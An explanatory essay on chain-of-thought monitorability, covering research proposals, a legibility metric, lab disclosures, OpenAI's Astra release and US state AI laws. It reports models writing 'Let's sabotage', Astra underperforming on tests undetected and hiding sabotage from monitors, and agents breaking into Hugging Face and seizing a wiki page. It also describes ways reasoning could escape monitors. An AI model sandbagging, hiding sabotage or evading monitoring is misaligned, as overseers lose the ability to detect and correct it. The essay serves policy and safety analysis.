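Readable chains of thought began as a by-product of how language models are built and trained, without extra effort from AI labs. The models learn from human writing, so they tend to reason in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that they also have to write some of their reasoning down. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text. For a long problem, it must write out intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. A second program, called a monitor, can read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In experiments, models have written things like "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

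Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which labs could lose this:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in plain English.
- A penalty for long reasoning, which would make a model faster, could teach it to skip important steps.
- Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable may teach a model to write acceptable reasoning while it does something else.
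- New designs let a model do more of its thinking in internal numbers, without turning it into words.

The first, second and fourth could all make a model better or cheaper to run, so a lab that wants readable reasoning may have to give up some of the gain. Unlike the 40 hours on a module, this loss recurs with every task. If readable reasoning made OpenAI's research agents 10 percent slower, the organization would lose about 0.3 agent-workdays for every human workday. In return, it would have a better chance of catching a rare and serious failure, but much of that benefit would go to people outside the lab.

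Korbak and colleagues, who include Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a lab might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. They didn't ask labs to promise to preserve monitorability, because they thought a small loss of it could be worth a large improvement in a model's behavior, and they warned that a firm commitment might rule out better safety methods. They also wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their companies to anything.

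### Google DeepMind's measure

The request for tests was the easiest to meet, and Google DeepMind researchers soon offered one. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade another model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, even if it is confused or explores wrong paths. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought in a language that person can't read could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

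They graded the model's reasoning only on hard problems that it solved. On easy problems, a model may not need its written reasoning and could invent it to justify an answer. On problems it failed, poor reasoning might reflect confusion instead of concealment. To check the grader, they damaged good reasoning, for example by encoding the text, inserting nonsense words or deleting steps. The scores fell as they should, and legibility dropped to between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum when the damage targeted it.

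The five models that Emmons and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97.3 and 99.9 percent for legibility and between 95.3 and 99.4 percent for coverage. The scores are high, but all five models date from 2025. Emmons and colleagues present the measure as a check on how models reason by default, and say it can't replace tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor. A lab can run it by giving a prompt to any capable model, so using it is evidence of interest in legibility more than of willingness to sacrifice anything for it.

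### What do the labs disclose?

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They scored 21 possible indicators for usefulness and practicality, then chose one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. They gave all three labs the same marks.

| Indicator | What it tells outsiders | All three labs |
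|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the raw reasoning, and details of the model's design | Whether the model still needs to reason in text | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behavior gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full |

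A partial mark usually means that a lab reported on only one area, used a research paper instead of its standard safety report, or gave summaries instead of data. Google DeepMind reports legibility on the kind of 0 to 4 scale its researchers proposed, while OpenAI and Anthropic use other measures, so outsiders can't easily compare the three. Outsiders also can't check most of the results without the raw reasoning. The labs have some reason to withhold it, since competitors could train on it and it may contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders. Several developers have already let METR read raw reasoning in a pilot study.

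Davies and Bearman chose their indicators partly because labs could report them easily, and they describe the expense as relatively low. But publishing bad results can bring unwelcome attention, so a lab that wanted only to look good would not do it. OpenAI disclosed that its new model's reasoning was harder to monitor, and it then faced considerable public scrutiny, including questions from a US senator.

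### The release of GPT-6 Astra

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, citing OpenAI's safety documents, reported that Astra's reasoning showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and that even a monitor with full access to its work did significantly worse than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

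News reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, OpenAI accepted less readable reasoning in exchange for a more efficient model. Korbak and colleagues had asked labs to weigh and document this kind of choice.

OpenAI defends Astra by arguing that it behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If it actually misbehaves half as often, monitors could miss twice as large a share of its misbehavior without missing more in total. But monitors raised those flags, and if they relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its incriminating reasoning. OpenAI also points out that the worst results came from tests that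 told the model to evade monitoring, which it may seldom do unprompted.

OpenAI now monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and it says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July if it had been running at the time. The tool already existed, so using it more widely would have taken little extra work, but OpenAI had not yet switched it on everywhere.

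The more disruptive option was to hold the model back until people could monitor it as well as they could monitor Sol. OpenAI's figures on another restriction suggest how much disruption that might have caused. After signs that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted it on August 7 to more secure research systems. In the following week, Astra's share of computing in the training experiments that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers used other models to make up about 85 percent of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2 percent.

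Holding back one model therefore wastes much less computing than it seems to. The lab instead loses time with its best model while rivals release theirs. OpenAI accepted that loss for security when it paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, but not for readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a lab's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

Astra is a single case, and the other two labs may soon face the same decision. Anthropic has raised concerns about the monitorability of its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although it still reasons legibly and doesn't hide its reasoning unprompted. Davies and Bearman report that most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless the others do too.

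### What state laws require

Voluntary disclosure also leaves a lab free to say nothing. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of an incident that OpenAI had not made public, in which several of its agents seized control of a page on a German wiki. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation.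 OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 of computing a day, and a thousand researchers at that rate would use more than $1 million in two days.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

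None of these rules sets a standard for internal code or requires that a person be able to understand it. The closest is a provision of the California law that requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A lab could meet this by describing its automatic monitors. The laws also don't require a model to reason in readable text, so a lab could release another model like Astra if it handled the risks as it promised in its framework.

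Audits could still create some demand for legibility, because an auditor is a competent person who did not build the system. If a lab promises in its framework that experts review security-sensitive code, an auditor can ask for the records and question the reviewers. A lab whose staff can't explain the code would take longer to answer every year, which is soon enough to affect a manager's budget. But a lab could avoid the extra work by promising less in its framework.
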